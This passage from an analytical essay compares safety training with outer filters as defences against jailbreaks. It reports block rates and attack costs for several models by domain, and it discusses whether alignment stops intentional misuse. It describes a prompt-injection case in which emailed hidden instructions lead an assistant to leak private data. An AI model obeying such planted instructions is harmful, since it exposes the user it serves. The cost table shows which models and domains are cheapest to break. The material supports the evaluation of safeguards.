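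In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an outer layer that screens requests and answers, and tested a model with and without them. On 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 86% of the time with only its own training and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, a roughly twentyfold drop in successful attacks. But the prompts drew on attacks already known to beat trained models, so the test makes training look weaker than it would to an attacker starting from nothing. The test also didn't include a helpful-only model, so it can't show how many of the attacks would have been unnecessary without safety training.

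The evidence for 2026 systems is less direct. Timm and colleagues recorded how many plain requests each service blocked before the model generated anything. The table shows the average across their two sets of requests, along with the cost of finding and confirming a universal attack.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
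|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 | 90% |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

The two weaker systems withstood the random attacks only in biology, the one domain where an outer filter blocked most plain requests. This suggests that the filter stopped the attacks rather than the models' training, though the companies may also have trained their models hardest on biology. A filter that blocked only a minority of requests evidently helped Grok 4.5 little in chemistry, which was its cheapest domain to break.

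GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest the opposite. It also resisted attacks in chemistry and explosives, where almost no requests were stopped before reaching the model. Its training may explain this, but so may filters that read the model's reasoning or answers, which these percentages exclude. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every plain request in every domain, so its perfect record gives almost no information about the underlying model. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic supplies to trusted organisations, as the same model without the safeguards. Running the same attacks on both would show how much protection the safeguards add.

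SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* happened to test Gemini 3.1 Pro both before and after Google began blocking requests at the interface. Refusals of dangerous biology questions rose by almost 30%, and the model answered as many harmless questions as before. This test also used plain requests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report safeguards separately for each way they offer a model, because the protections may differ.

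There is some evidence that training helps make models harder to break. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that it used new safety training techniques to make Astra more robust, although it also tested the model heavily and fixed the weaknesses it found. Sheshadri and colleagues gave extra refusal training to an open model with no outer layers of defense, and the best attack became much less successful.

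Dividing the credit between training and filters may be the wrong approach, because their effects multiply. Suppose an attack gets past a model's training one time in ten and past a filter one time in twenty. If the two fail independently, the attack works once in 200 attempts. Without the training, it would work once in 20, so training makes the attacker need ten times as many attempts, even though the filter stops more of them. The filter would also flag about 190 of the 200 attempts, which gives the company good reason to close the account. Real layers don't fail independently, however. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the filter may also hide it from the model.

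### Accidental and intentional harm

Training may never have been the right defence against adversaries. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, written when Google's chatbot was called Bard, that RLHF succeeded at preventing accidental harms. Earlier models would produce bigoted text for users who hadn't asked for it, which made them unfit for public use. After RLHF, users had to work to get such text. On this view, we should expect a successful safety method to make bad outputs much rarer without making them comparably hard to elicit on purpose.

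Adversaries with enough resources don't need to defeat a chatbot's training. A government can train its own model, and a scammer or terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to fine-tune the refusals out of an open one. Casual users, such as a teenager who wants to bully a classmate, rely on finished products, whose makers can fix the sampling settings, scan for known attack strings and ban accounts. Because other attackers can get models without safeguards, society should protect the things they target, such as social media and software.

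The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro support the middle part of this argument, and so does the spread in FAR.AI's prices, since an attacker whom one company blocks can try another. But the argument assumes that attackers don't need the best models. That is reasonable for scams and disinformation, though less so for finding software flaws that only the best models can find. In such cases, strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse until open-weight models catch up. SecureBio puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones, and the UK institute cites a gap of four to eight months. The institute argues that defenders can use this time, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare.

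Narayanan and colleagues concede that training "raises the bar for the adversary and strengthens other defenses". The disagreement is about how much harder it makes an attack and which attackers that stops. Having to spend fifteen minutes on a public method will deter few people who mean harm, but needing seven hours of an expert's time, on a service that watches for failed attempts, would probably deter most, because few of them are experts.

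Their distinction also becomes less clear when a model acts for its user. They point out that someone can email hidden instructions to a person whose assistant reads the mail, and the assistant may then hand over private data. The harm is intentional even though the user has done nothing wrong. Closing the user's account would not fix this, and they call it "extremely dubious" to rely mainly on the model's training in such a product.
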